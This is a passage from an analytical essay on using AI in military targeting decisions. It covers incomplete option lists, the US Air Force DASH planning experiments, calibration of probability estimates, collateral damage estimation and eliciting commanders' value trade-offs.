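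Waiting can also be the best option. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the people near the battery will have left in an hour, and that there is a 20 per cent chance the battery will have moved by then. If it is still there, the pilot can make a close attack with no bystanders, worth 30 points; if it has gone, the pilot holds fire and scores 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, compared with 20 for a close attack now. A pilot whose list left out waiting would attack at once and put bystanders at risk, even though every number on the list was correct.

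Omitting outcomes can be a more serious mistake. Suppose the battery stands beside a pumping station that supplies a town with water. A close attack has a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the station, and a long-range attack has a 20 per cent chance. The commander would value the loss of the station at −100.

| Alternative | Score without the station | Score with the station |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now from close range | 20 | −20 |
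| Attack now from long range | 5 | −15 |
| Wait an hour, then attack from close range | 24 | −8 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |

With the station on the list, every attack scores below zero and the pilot should hold fire. Leaving the station off has the same effect as giving it a value of zero. A commander would probably stop and think before typing a zero beside a town's water supply, but has no reason to if the entry never appears. Drawing up the list is therefore partly a value judgment, even when the person or program doing it assigns no values.

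No list can include everything. Savage accepted that people have to reason about simplified versions of their problems, which he called "small worlds". A reasonable standard is that nothing missing should be able to change the choice. Suppose *A* scores higher than *B*, and the list omits a harm with a value of −*v*. If harms simply add up, as they do here, including it reverses the order when

$$v\,(p_A - p_B) > EU(A) - EU(B)$$

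where *p_A* and *p_B* are the probabilities of the harm under each alternative. For the close attack against holding fire, the left side is 100 × 0.4 = 40 and the right side is 20, so the station matters. A harm that is equally likely under every alternative, holding fire included, cancels out, and the analyst can safely ignore it. When two alternatives score almost the same, even a small omission can decide between them.

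### The Air Force's experiments

DeWees and colleagues expected machines to find options that people had missed. The US Air Force has since run a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams build planning tools and military operators try them in simulated battles. The tools propose candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action.

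DASH 2, in July 2025, involved six companies and a team of Air Force programmers. Their tools had to find the best available weapon system for destroying an identified target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 400 times as many plans per minute. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster, so the two figures can't describe the same comparison.

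In an hour, software from each of two companies generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's official account. The Air Force judged the software about as accurate as people, though only about 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid. Claude described the errors as subtle. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the example of plans that proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather.

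Some operators saw options they would otherwise have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a space-based sensor might do the job without endangering the aircraft. This supports DeWees and colleagues' claim, at least for choosing between known equipment. However, the task began with a target to destroy, so even a list of 300 solutions would not include holding fire.

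The problems in DASH 3, held in September 2025, were broader and ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools generated plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable" and tactically valid. The operators took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

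The comparison favoured the machines in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the briefing data for its software. The Air Force did the judging itself, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges or explains how they decided what was viable. The organisers had not fully built weather into the simulation and added effects such as airfield closures by hand, so the 97 per cent is weak evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of mistake seen in DASH 2. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

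Even a fair comparison would have measured only the share of listed plans that would work, not how many good plans were missing. A tool that proposed a hundred minor variations on one workable airstrike would score 100 per cent, even if the best choice was to wait.

The 2026 experiments have not filled this gap. In May, the Air Force combined three kinds of tool: one to identify possible threats and other objects of interest, one to match weapons and other capabilities to them, and one to generate plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, a captain says the team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment in the series but doesn't give the number of options or the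 share that would work.

### What language models leave out

Research on language models provides more evidence about omissions. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, when a military staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. For each of ten fictional crises, each model read ten to twelve documents and wrote a brief. Planning experts had written 1,257 requirements for the briefs, such as recognising a particular risk or not treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

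The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of these items right. Across the models tested under the main conditions, briefs included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those that the model had to infer. They were especially weak on what the commander still needed to find out (31 per cent). About six in ten failures were plain omissions. In one case, a document named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners".

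An omission of this kind is hard to catch because the brief contains no false sentence. A model could omit the pumping station in the same way, if a document mentions it and the model's summary refers only to "local infrastructure". Raising the models' reasoning effort didn't reliably help. It moved their scores up in some cases and down in others, by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1.

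Another language model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs. Where a majority of four trained planners agreed on a verdict, it gave the same verdict 78 per cent of the time. It also agreed with individual planners about as much as they agreed with one another. But no planners wrote briefs of their own, so the test can't show whether a human staff would leave out less.

Long lists may also contain less variety than they seem to. *Not Yet* (2026) compares people with language models at Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several contests. The models' strategies were similar to one another, while the human strategies varied more and did better. Dividing resources in a game is much simpler than planning an attack, but the result is a reason to check how many different kinds of option a list contains, as well as how many options.

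Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe teams at the US Army War College using an AI planning system based on GPT-4o in July 2025. In one wargame, the system's first plan ignored resource limits. The team built on the plan and took half an hour to notice the flaw, and even then one member replied that "the machine said it was okay". In another exercise, about a Chinese cyber-attack, the system never suggested considering Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned. The lead facilitator noticed the omission.

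Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot come up with a possibility absent from its inputs and training. Two anecdotes about an older model can't establish that, as they partly concede by calling their evidence anecdotal. The students had overlooked Taiwan too. Still, the second exercise shows how people and software can keep missing the same possibility when they work from the same documents.

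A list of alternatives can be biased towards certain kinds of action as well as incomplete. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) reviews a 2024 comparison of expert players and language models in a simulated US-China crisis. The models broadly followed the human strategies but were more inclined towards aggressive actions such as pre-emptive strikes. Those models are now old, and the comparison examined the actions they chose rather than the alternatives they listed, so newer planning tools need their own tests.

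The way developers score plans can also introduce bias. *WARBENCH* (2026) argues that most evaluations of military language models still measure tactical success, and warns against optimising for enemy casualties or captured territory. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), one method generates eight candidate enemy responses and returns only the highest-scoring one. The quality criteria include combined-arms balance, supply and tempo, but civilian harm is not a separate item. A planning tool that filtered a commander's own options this way could discard the least harmful ones before the commander saw them.

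### The case for an option generator

French and Lindsay want AI to widen a person's view of the choice but leave the decision to that person. People under stress develop tunnel vision, or believe they have only two options when there are more. Too much information can also overwhelm them. Software can process that information quickly and set out several courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks.

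French and Lindsay give the example of Haditha, Iraq, where US marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. A bomb had just killed one of the marines, and an analysis they cite found that the others failed to notice that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of weapons. French and Lindsay suggest that a system might have pointed this out without recommending an action, or reminded the marines of the rules on when they could fire.

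French and Lindsay insist that a system that offers options must never offer only one, because people would treat it as an instruction. They would also leave the interpretation of the law to people, who must remain free to reject something legal as unethical. DeWees and colleagues give machines a wider role that includes acting on pre-set values, which French and Lindsay would rule out.

The narrower role French and Lindsay give the software is easier to defend, because a person can still reject every option or add another. But the software would still contain value judgments. They want the system to present "appropriate" options that balance legal, ethical and practical limits, and they accept that programmers would have to decide how to balance competing objectives. A program that removes inappropriate options has already applied somebody's interpretation of the law. One remedy is to show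 doubtful options with a warning and let a lawyer or commander remove them.

Requiring more than one option isn't enough either, because the pilot's two attacks would satisfy that rule and still give her the kind of false dilemma French and Lindsay want to prevent.

### Do experienced people need a list?

Research on naturalistic decision-making, which studies experienced people at work rather than volunteers in laboratories, casts doubt on the whole approach. In 1986 the psychologist Gary Klein, with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, published a study of 26 experienced fire commanders. In more than 80 per cent of the 156 decisions they examined, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew a typical response to it. Fewer than 12 per cent of the decisions showed any sign of comparing options side by side.

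Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. The commander imagines carrying out the first option that comes to mind. If it seems likely to work, she acts on it, and if not, she adapts it or tries another. If Klein is right, a pilot reading through a list may lose time and gain nothing, since her first idea is usually workable. The 300 solutions per problem in DASH 2 would take even longer to check, especially since spotting the subtle errors among them takes expertise.

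An explicit list is worth having because people can inspect it and attach values to it. This is a better reason than the one DeWees and colleagues give, that a machine needs explicit steps even if a pilot does not. Their reason holds for a machine that calculates expected utility, but engineers can also train a neural network to go straight from sensor data to an action, much as Klein's commanders go from recognition to response. Such a network would need no list, but it would also have no obvious place for a commander to enter her values.

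Recognition also has limits. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people get good feedback. A pilot usually learns whether she hit the missile, but she may never learn who was in the building next to it. Her experience is so a better guide to ways of attacking than to harm on the ground, and a checklist of outcomes would probably help her more than a long list of attacks. If French and Lindsay's source is right, the problem at Haditha was the marines' first reading of the situation.

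How well each side's case applies depends partly on how much time there is. A headquarters planning a strike for next week has time to compare alternatives that a pilot under fire lacks. When there is time, people can write down their own options before seeing the machine's, which preserves the benefit of experience and reduces the risk of building on a flawed first plan. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly advise planners to think about a problem before consulting the AI.

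### Signs of a short or slanted list

DeWees and colleagues would require developers to show that their systems' lists do not favour "wanton destruction", but they don't describe a test. A reviewer could look for the following:

- The list has no option to hold fire, wait or gather more information. Sometimes the cause lies in the task itself, as in DASH 2, where the tools started with a target to destroy.
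- Dozens of options turn out to be the same attack with a different route, weapon or time. Grouping them by what they would do to the target and the people nearby shows how many real alternatives there are.
- One option looks good only because the others are plainly worse on every count.
- The outcomes describe enemy and friendly losses in detail but reduce civilian harm to a general word such as "risk", or leave out lasting damage to water, power or hospitals.
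- The source documents mention a person, place or danger that appears nowhere in the outcomes. To find this, the reviewer has to start from the documents, since the list itself gives no hint of what is missing.
- Running the system again on the same information produces important new options or harms.
- Nobody can say how many options the software discarded, or by what score. The reviewer should see a sample of the discarded ones, including the least destructive.
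- The leading option is ahead by only a few points. In the pilot's case, the close attack beats holding fire by 20, so an unlisted harm equivalent to more than 0.2 expected bystander deaths would reverse the choice.
- The system still recommends an attack in test cases where the designers have made waiting the best choice, or have mentioned a serious civilian danger in only one of the documents.

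## Estimating the probabilities

Each outcome on the list then needs a probability. DeWees and colleagues are more confident about this step than about any other, and call machines "hands-down better suited" to it because people make mistakes with base rates and chains of events.

The pilot needs several different probabilities, though. Test firings can show how often her weapon hits, but not whether the object on her screen is a decoy or whether the crew will drive off before she arrives. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. We should be equally careful about extending praise from one type to another.

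### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl began the systematic comparison of expert judgment and statistical formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He was interested in how people combine information once they have it. An expert can form a judgment from a patient's test scores, history and interview notes, or a formula can turn the same kind of information into a prediction by a fixed rule. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared these methods on questions such as who would succeed at college and which parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

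Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, so "hands-down" is too strong for this evidence. But even when accuracy is equal, the formula is preferable if speed or cost matters. The formulas also kept their advantage regardless of the experts' experience.

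Much of that advantage seems to come from consistency. Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a simple formula for each clinician that imitated their judgments, and most of the formulas diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no extra knowledge, but they gave each score the same weight every time, which a tired or distracted person does not.

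Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he has just broken his leg. The friend should overrule the formula. An operator who hears on the radio that a family is leaving in a white van is in the same position. But people identify too many such exceptions. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula generally did worse than the formula alone. This supports DeWees and colleagues' view that human corrections should be marginal, at least where the formula has a good record on similar cases.

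### How well officials judge uncertainty

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials, whose work is much closer to military command than that of clinicians or parole boards. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at four institutions for advanced military education. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

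Friedman examined the officials' calibration, or how closely their stated probabilities matched how often they were right. If a person is well calibrated, the statements they consider 90 per cent likely should be true nine times in ten. The officials' 90 per cent statements were true 57 per cent of the time, and their 10 per cent statements were true 32 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A group of 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys was about as overconfident.

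He also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.250. They did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But the Brier score penalises overconfidence heavily. An answer of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so if 57 per cent of the statements are true, the average score is about 0.35. Answering 57 per cent instead would have lowered it to about 0.25.

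The officials also leaned towards believing whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some of them whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities given for such pairs should add up to 100 per cent, but they came to 110. An officer asked "Is this van hostile?" may therefore give a higher probability that it is hostile than one asked "Is this van harmless?" on the same evidence.

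Some officials spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence before they began. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because they became more cautious. This is a good improvement for two minutes of training, but even these officials would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over a real assessment. Friedman notes that David Mandel and Alan Barnes found the opposite problem, underconfidence, in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The people in Ward Edwards's experiments with poker chips were also too cautious. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) suggested that people respond to how striking the evidence is and pay too little attention to how much of it there is and how reliable it is. They would then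 make too much of one vivid report and too little of many dull ones, which could explain both overconfidence and underconfidence.

Friedman's earlier work gives reasons to express probabilities as numbers. Friedman, Joshua Baker, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Richard Zeckhauser (2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to broad categories like those that intelligence analysts express in words such as "likely". The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. In experiments by Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But they became more overconfident when they had to produce the numbers themselves.

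Friedman's results are a good reason not to rely on an officer's unaided hunch about a probability, but they can't show that the software available to that officer would do better, because he didn't test any machines.

### What a flag is worth

A machine can be accurate and still give misleading probabilities. Take again the detector that flags 90 per cent of hostile vans and 5 per cent of harmless ones, in a district where 1 per cent of white vans are hostile. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged van is hostile is

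$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.009}{0.0585} \approx 0.15$$

The detector classifies about 95 per cent of all vans correctly, even though most of its flags are wrong. A rule that called every van harmless would be right 99 per cent of the time and would never find a hostile one. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when hostile vans are rare. "Error rate" is ambiguous for the same reason, because it could mean the 5 per cent of harmless vans that the detector flags or the 85 per cent of flagged vans that are harmless. Readers need to know which meaning applies to any such figure, including the roughly 10 per cent that press reports give for the Israeli system Lavender.

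Even if the detector flagged every hostile van, the probability that a flagged van was hostile would rise only to 17 per cent. To reach the 80 per cent standard in the earlier example, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from one harmless van in 20 to about one in 440. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the van, the probability would rise to 77 per cent, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. The same condition applies to the reports in Edwards's system.

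This kind of mistake killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in Kabul in August 2021. US forces had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city, and they followed the wrong one for about eight hours before firing at it.

Calibration can fail even when the detector works as it did in testing. Suppose its developers trained it on pictures in which half the vans were hostile. In that set, 95 per cent of flagged vans were hostile, so the developers might reasonably have the display show "95 per cent". In the district, only about 15 per cent of flagged vans would be hostile. Somebody who knows the local base rate can correct the figure, but the base rate may be a guess. If people know only that between 0.5 and 5 per cent of white vans are hostile, the probability that a flagged van is hostile could be anywhere from 8 to 49 per cent.

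A buyer needs to test both whether the system is well calibrated, so that its percentages match what happens, and whether it separates hostile vans from harmless ones. If 1 per cent of the vans in a district were hostile, a program that reported a 1 per cent chance for every van would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it could not tell which vans were hostile.

Machines can be overconfident. In 2017 Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss, Yu Sun and Kilian Weinberger found that the neural networks then used to recognise images were more confident than their accuracy justified, although older, smaller networks had been fairly well calibrated. A simple adjustment, fitted to examples with known answers, largely solved the problem. Two years later Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested such corrections on images altered by, for instance, blur or noise. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the changes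 grew, and good calibration on the original images didn't guarantee good calibration on the altered ones. So a machine's overconfidence is easier to correct than an officer's, as long as the new cases resemble the ones used for the correction.

### What changes in war

Meehl's comparisons came from settings where similar cases recur and the outcomes eventually become known, as when a college finds out which students graduate. War provides fewer cases, and they are less alike. With only a handful of cases, a flexible model can fit the past perfectly by learning its coincidences, which is called overfitting. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a Marine Corps University journal article, lists overfitting among the inherent risks of machine learning.

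The recorded outcomes are also less trustworthy. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the US government counted all men of military age in a drone strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved otherwise. A model trained on records like these would predict very few civilian deaths, and would seem well calibrated when its developers checked it against other records compiled the same way.

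An algorithm's estimates may also be less accurate when the battlefield differs from its training data. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that worked well until people changed their habits in the 2020 pandemic. They also warn that a program trained to spot flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. In a military example that Bloomberg reported in 2024, soldiers at one US Army corps identified tanks more accurately than the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for fusing intelligence and handling targets. The soldiers were correct 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but below 30 per cent in snow. The software may well be better now.

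An enemy will produce such differences on purpose. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) quotes Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, as saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but it concerns a front line where both sides have had years to learn what the other's sensors can detect, so a detection rate measured last month may already be too high.

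Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Probasco and colleagues compare it to tossing a coin. More tosses make it clearer that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, but they don't help predict the next toss. An enemy commander's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way. Probasco and colleagues would trust a forecast of where a ballistic missile will land, because it rests on well-understood physics, but would be much more sceptical of any forecast of what people will do.

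None of this automatically favours human estimates. An officer has seen even fewer battles than the model was trained on, and gets the same bad feedback about who died. People can sometimes tell that a situation has changed, and DeWees and colleagues rely on them to notice when training data are unrepresentative, but that safeguard failed in Iran.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under twelve, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the main targeting database still listed it as a military facility, although an analyst had recorded changes at the site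 in a separate system in 2019. Some staff at US Central Command apparently expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself.

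If these accounts are right, people left the software to make a check that DeWees and colleagues expect people to make. The database entry also gave a category when it should have given a probability. The satellite pictures that targeting staff reportedly used were about seven years old. If, for illustration, 3 per cent of the sites in such a database change their use each year, the chance that an unchecked entry is still correct after seven years is 0.97⁷, or about 81 per cent. A planner who saw "military facility, 81 per cent, last checked seven years ago" would have had a reason to check again.

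### How planners estimate collateral damage

In a calculation like the pilot's, the figures for bystanders would come from a collateral damage estimate, which Schmitt and Thurnher thought software could produce. A 2009 instruction from the Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describes the American procedure for making these estimates, although later versions may differ in detail.

Analysts start with quick checks and move to slower ones only if needed. They confirm what the target is and look for homes, schools, hospitals and other civilian places nearby. They then mark the area around the aim point where the weapon could do harm, allowing for how far it may miss. If no civilian building lies inside that area, they rate the risk as low and stop. If one does, they check whether a smaller warhead, a delayed fuse or a different direction of attack would spare it. If civilians are still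 at risk, they estimate how many would die or be seriously injured.

For that estimate they use tables of how many people a type of building usually holds by day and by night. The arithmetic is roughly

$$\text{expected casualties} = \text{floor area affected} \times \text{people per unit of area} \times \text{share killed or badly hurt}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the weapon affects 600 square metres of a house, the table gives two people per 100 square metres at night, and a quarter of them would be casualties. The estimate is 12 × 0.25 = 3 casualties. If displaced families have moved in and there are ten people per 100 square metres, the correct figure is 15. Tests and physics can make the casualty rate fairly reliable, but they can't show who has moved into the house. If the database lists the building as a barracks, the estimate for its occupants is zero, because combatants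 don't count as collateral damage.

The 2009 instruction acknowledges that the method assumes weapons work as designed and does not account for passers-by whose presence nobody can predict or for secondary explosions. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside went off in a blast far larger than planners had expected, killing at least 70 civilians.

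Measurements of how often the estimates are wrong differ widely. The legal scholar Gregory McNeal (2014) reported US military figures in which fewer than 1 per cent of planned strikes that had gone through the procedure harmed civilians. Where harm occurred, the cause was mistaken identification in 70 per cent of cases and a weapon malfunction in 22 per cent. Commanders had knowingly accepted the harm in only 8 per cent. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal (2017) visited the sites of 103 air strikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq and concluded that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

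The two sets of figures cover different campaigns and probably different mixtures of planned and hurried strikes, so neither refutes the other. But Khan and Gopal looked for the dead on the ground, while the coalition relied largely on what it could see from the air, and aerial video doesn't show people under a collapsed roof. If nobody visits the site, a forecast of zero civilian deaths is recorded as correct, and the next forecast relies on a record that is too favourable. Visiting a random sample of strike sites could correct this, but using software to produce the estimates faster would not.

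McNeal's breakdown also suggests that better estimates of who or what is at the target would save the most lives. Seventy per cent of the cases began with a mistake about this, and refining the blast model would do little to prevent them.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough

DeWees and colleagues would have machines estimate the probabilities and people set the values. This division works only if the probabilities can be estimated without value judgments, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether they can.

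Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make value judgments in their scientific work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. By the same argument, an intelligence analyst who reports that a building is empty has already decided, perhaps without noticing, how bad it would be if there were people inside.

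Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that the scientist's job is to report how probable a hypothesis is, not to accept or reject it. Whoever has to act can then decide whether that probability is high enough. He pointed out that people may use one finding for many purposes. For example, a batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a single verdict that it is "safe" cannot suit both. DeWees and colleagues give the machine the same role as Jeffrey's scientist.

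The reply works well when the screen shows the pilot "hostile, 15 per cent", because she can compare that number with the probability she thinks an attack requires, and she can change her standard with the stakes. It does not work when the screen shows only the word "target", which, like the "hostile" label mentioned earlier, already contains somebody else's standard. If the developers had the software label anything above 10 per cent a target, a van at 15 per cent looks the same as a van at 99 per cent, and a commander who would never attack at 15 per cent cannot apply her own values.

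Human reports can have the same defect. In one part of Friedman's study, officials used the standard vocabulary of US intelligence instead of numbers, and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. A commander who hears "almost certain" has to guess what probability the analyst meant and how far to trust it.

The obvious remedy is to show the commander the number, but a system that scans 10,000 vehicles a day can't usefully show her 10,000 percentages, so it needs a cut-off for which vehicles she sees. She could at least set that cut-off herself and keep it separate from the standard for attacking. It can be low, because looking at a harmless van takes little of her attention. The percentage should also stay with the vehicle's details as they pass from one headquarters to the next, since "15 per cent" can easily become "suspected" and then "target" along the way.

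Heather Douglas (2000) raised a harder problem for Jeffrey, because she found value judgments in the work that comes before any probability. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists had to examine slides of rat livers and decide which ones showed tumours. Some slides were borderline, and over the years different experts counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. Calling the borderline slides cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while calling them healthy risks leaving people exposed. The final probability depends on those choices, and nobody can tell from it how they were made.

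People who prepare training data for a military detector face similar choices. A blurred tube on a man's shoulder might be a rocket launcher or a length of pipe. If labellers must mark doubtful tubes as launchers, the detector will learn to give higher probabilities to every such picture, including those of men carrying pipe. The commander sees a 15 per cent probability of a launcher and does not know that another team's labels would have produced 8 per cent.

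Much of this can be fixed in Jeffrey's spirit. Labellers can record their doubt ("launcher, 60 per cent") instead of forcing a yes or no, and developers can train the detector under both conventions and report the range of results. The commander could then base a judgement on "8 to 15 per cent". Rudner had anticipated part of this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability is also accepting a hypothesis, that this is the right probability. Jeffrey avoided this by treating a probability as a degree of belief, which a person simply has and does not need to accept. That is more convincing for a person than for software. Before the detector's numbers reach any commander, somebody has to decide that it has passed enough tests to go into service, and how many are enough depends on how bad its mistakes would be.

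## Obtaining value trade-offs from people

The pilot can't use an estimate of 0.1 bystander deaths to choose whether to attack until somebody decides how much a death counts. DeWees and colleagues leave that decision to commanders, who must state their trade-offs precisely enough for an algorithm to use. Few commanders have numbers ready for these trade-offs. Decision analysts obtain them by elicitation, which means asking a person structured questions until her answers yield numbers she accepts as her own.

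### The carrier and the fighters

DeWees and colleagues give the example of a commander who assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing one of her own fighter jets. To test these numbers, they compare two outcomes. Destroying one carrier without loss is worth 1,000 points. Destroying two carriers and losing two fighters is worth 2 × 1,000 − 2 × 500, which is also 1,000, so the commander should be indifferent between the two. If she strongly prefers one, the points don't reflect her values and she should change them.

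This indifference check relies on the formula

$$U = 1000c - 500f$$

where *c* is the number of carriers destroyed and *f* the number of fighters lost. The formula assumes that each further carrier or fighter counts as much as the one before, and that gains and losses simply add up.

Suppose the enemy has two carriers. Sinking one weakens its fleet, but sinking both ends its ability to launch aircraft at sea, so the second carrier might be worth 2,000 points to the commander. She would then much prefer sinking two carriers and losing two fighters (a net 2,000 points) to sinking one carrier and losing none (1,000). The check would reveal the problem, but no single value for a carrier would solve it. If she entered the average, 1,500, the algorithm would give up as many as three fighters for the first carrier, but she would give up at most two. The value of a fighter also depends on how many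 she has. Losing two out of two hundred is a setback, but losing two out of four might leave her own ships undefended.

Gains and losses can also depend on each other. Compare two gambles on the toss of a coin. In one, the commander either sinks the carrier without loss or loses a fighter and misses the carrier. In the other, she either sinks the carrier and loses a fighter, or nothing happens. Both give her an even chance of sinking the carrier and an even chance of losing a fighter, and the formula scores both at 250. But a commander who thinks it worse to lose a pilot for nothing will prefer the gamble in which the loss comes only with success. Keeney and Raiffa treated indifference between gambles of this kind as the condition for simply adding values, and gave other formulas for cases that fail it. With one carrier and one fighter at stake, for example, an analyst could write

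$$U = 1000c - 500f + 200cf$$

so that losing the fighter costs 500 points if the attack fails and 300 if it succeeds. Each extra term needs more questions, and DeWees and colleagues warn that troops will go back to simpler tools if entering their values isn't intuitive.

The carrier's 1,000 points also depend on an unstated value judgment. A carrier has a crew of hundreds or thousands, and DeWees and colleagues count enemy deaths among the harms of an attack. The commander should therefore have subtracted something for the sailors' lives before arriving at 1,000, but we can't tell from the number whether she did. Asking her to value the ship and the crew separately would make this clear.

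### Swings and gambles

People find it hard to assign points directly because a point has no meaning by itself. In swing weighting, the analyst asks about changes instead. For the pilot's attack, he might describe the worst combination of results, in which the missile survives, the pilot and her aircraft are lost, and one bystander dies. The commander picks the one result she would most want to change. If she picks the loss of the pilot and aircraft, saving them gets 100 points, and she rates the other two changes against that. Ratings of 20 for saving the bystander and 20 for destroying the missile would be in the same proportions as the values used so far, which were 500, 100 and 100.

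A trade-off must specify the size of each change, so "lives matter more than aircraft" is not one until somebody says how many of each. If ten bystanders died in the worst case instead of one, saving them all should get 200 points instead of 20, twice as many as saving the pilot and aircraft. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range of outcomes changes. A commander who still gave 20 points would cut the value of each bystander's life by nine-tenths without noticing.

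Choices between gambles also measure how a person feels about risk. The analyst offers the commander a choice between holding fire, with nothing gained or lost, and an attack that will either destroy the missile without loss or lose the pilot and aircraft for nothing. He varies the chance of success, *p*, until she no longer prefers either option. With the values above, that happens when

$$100p - 500(1-p) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

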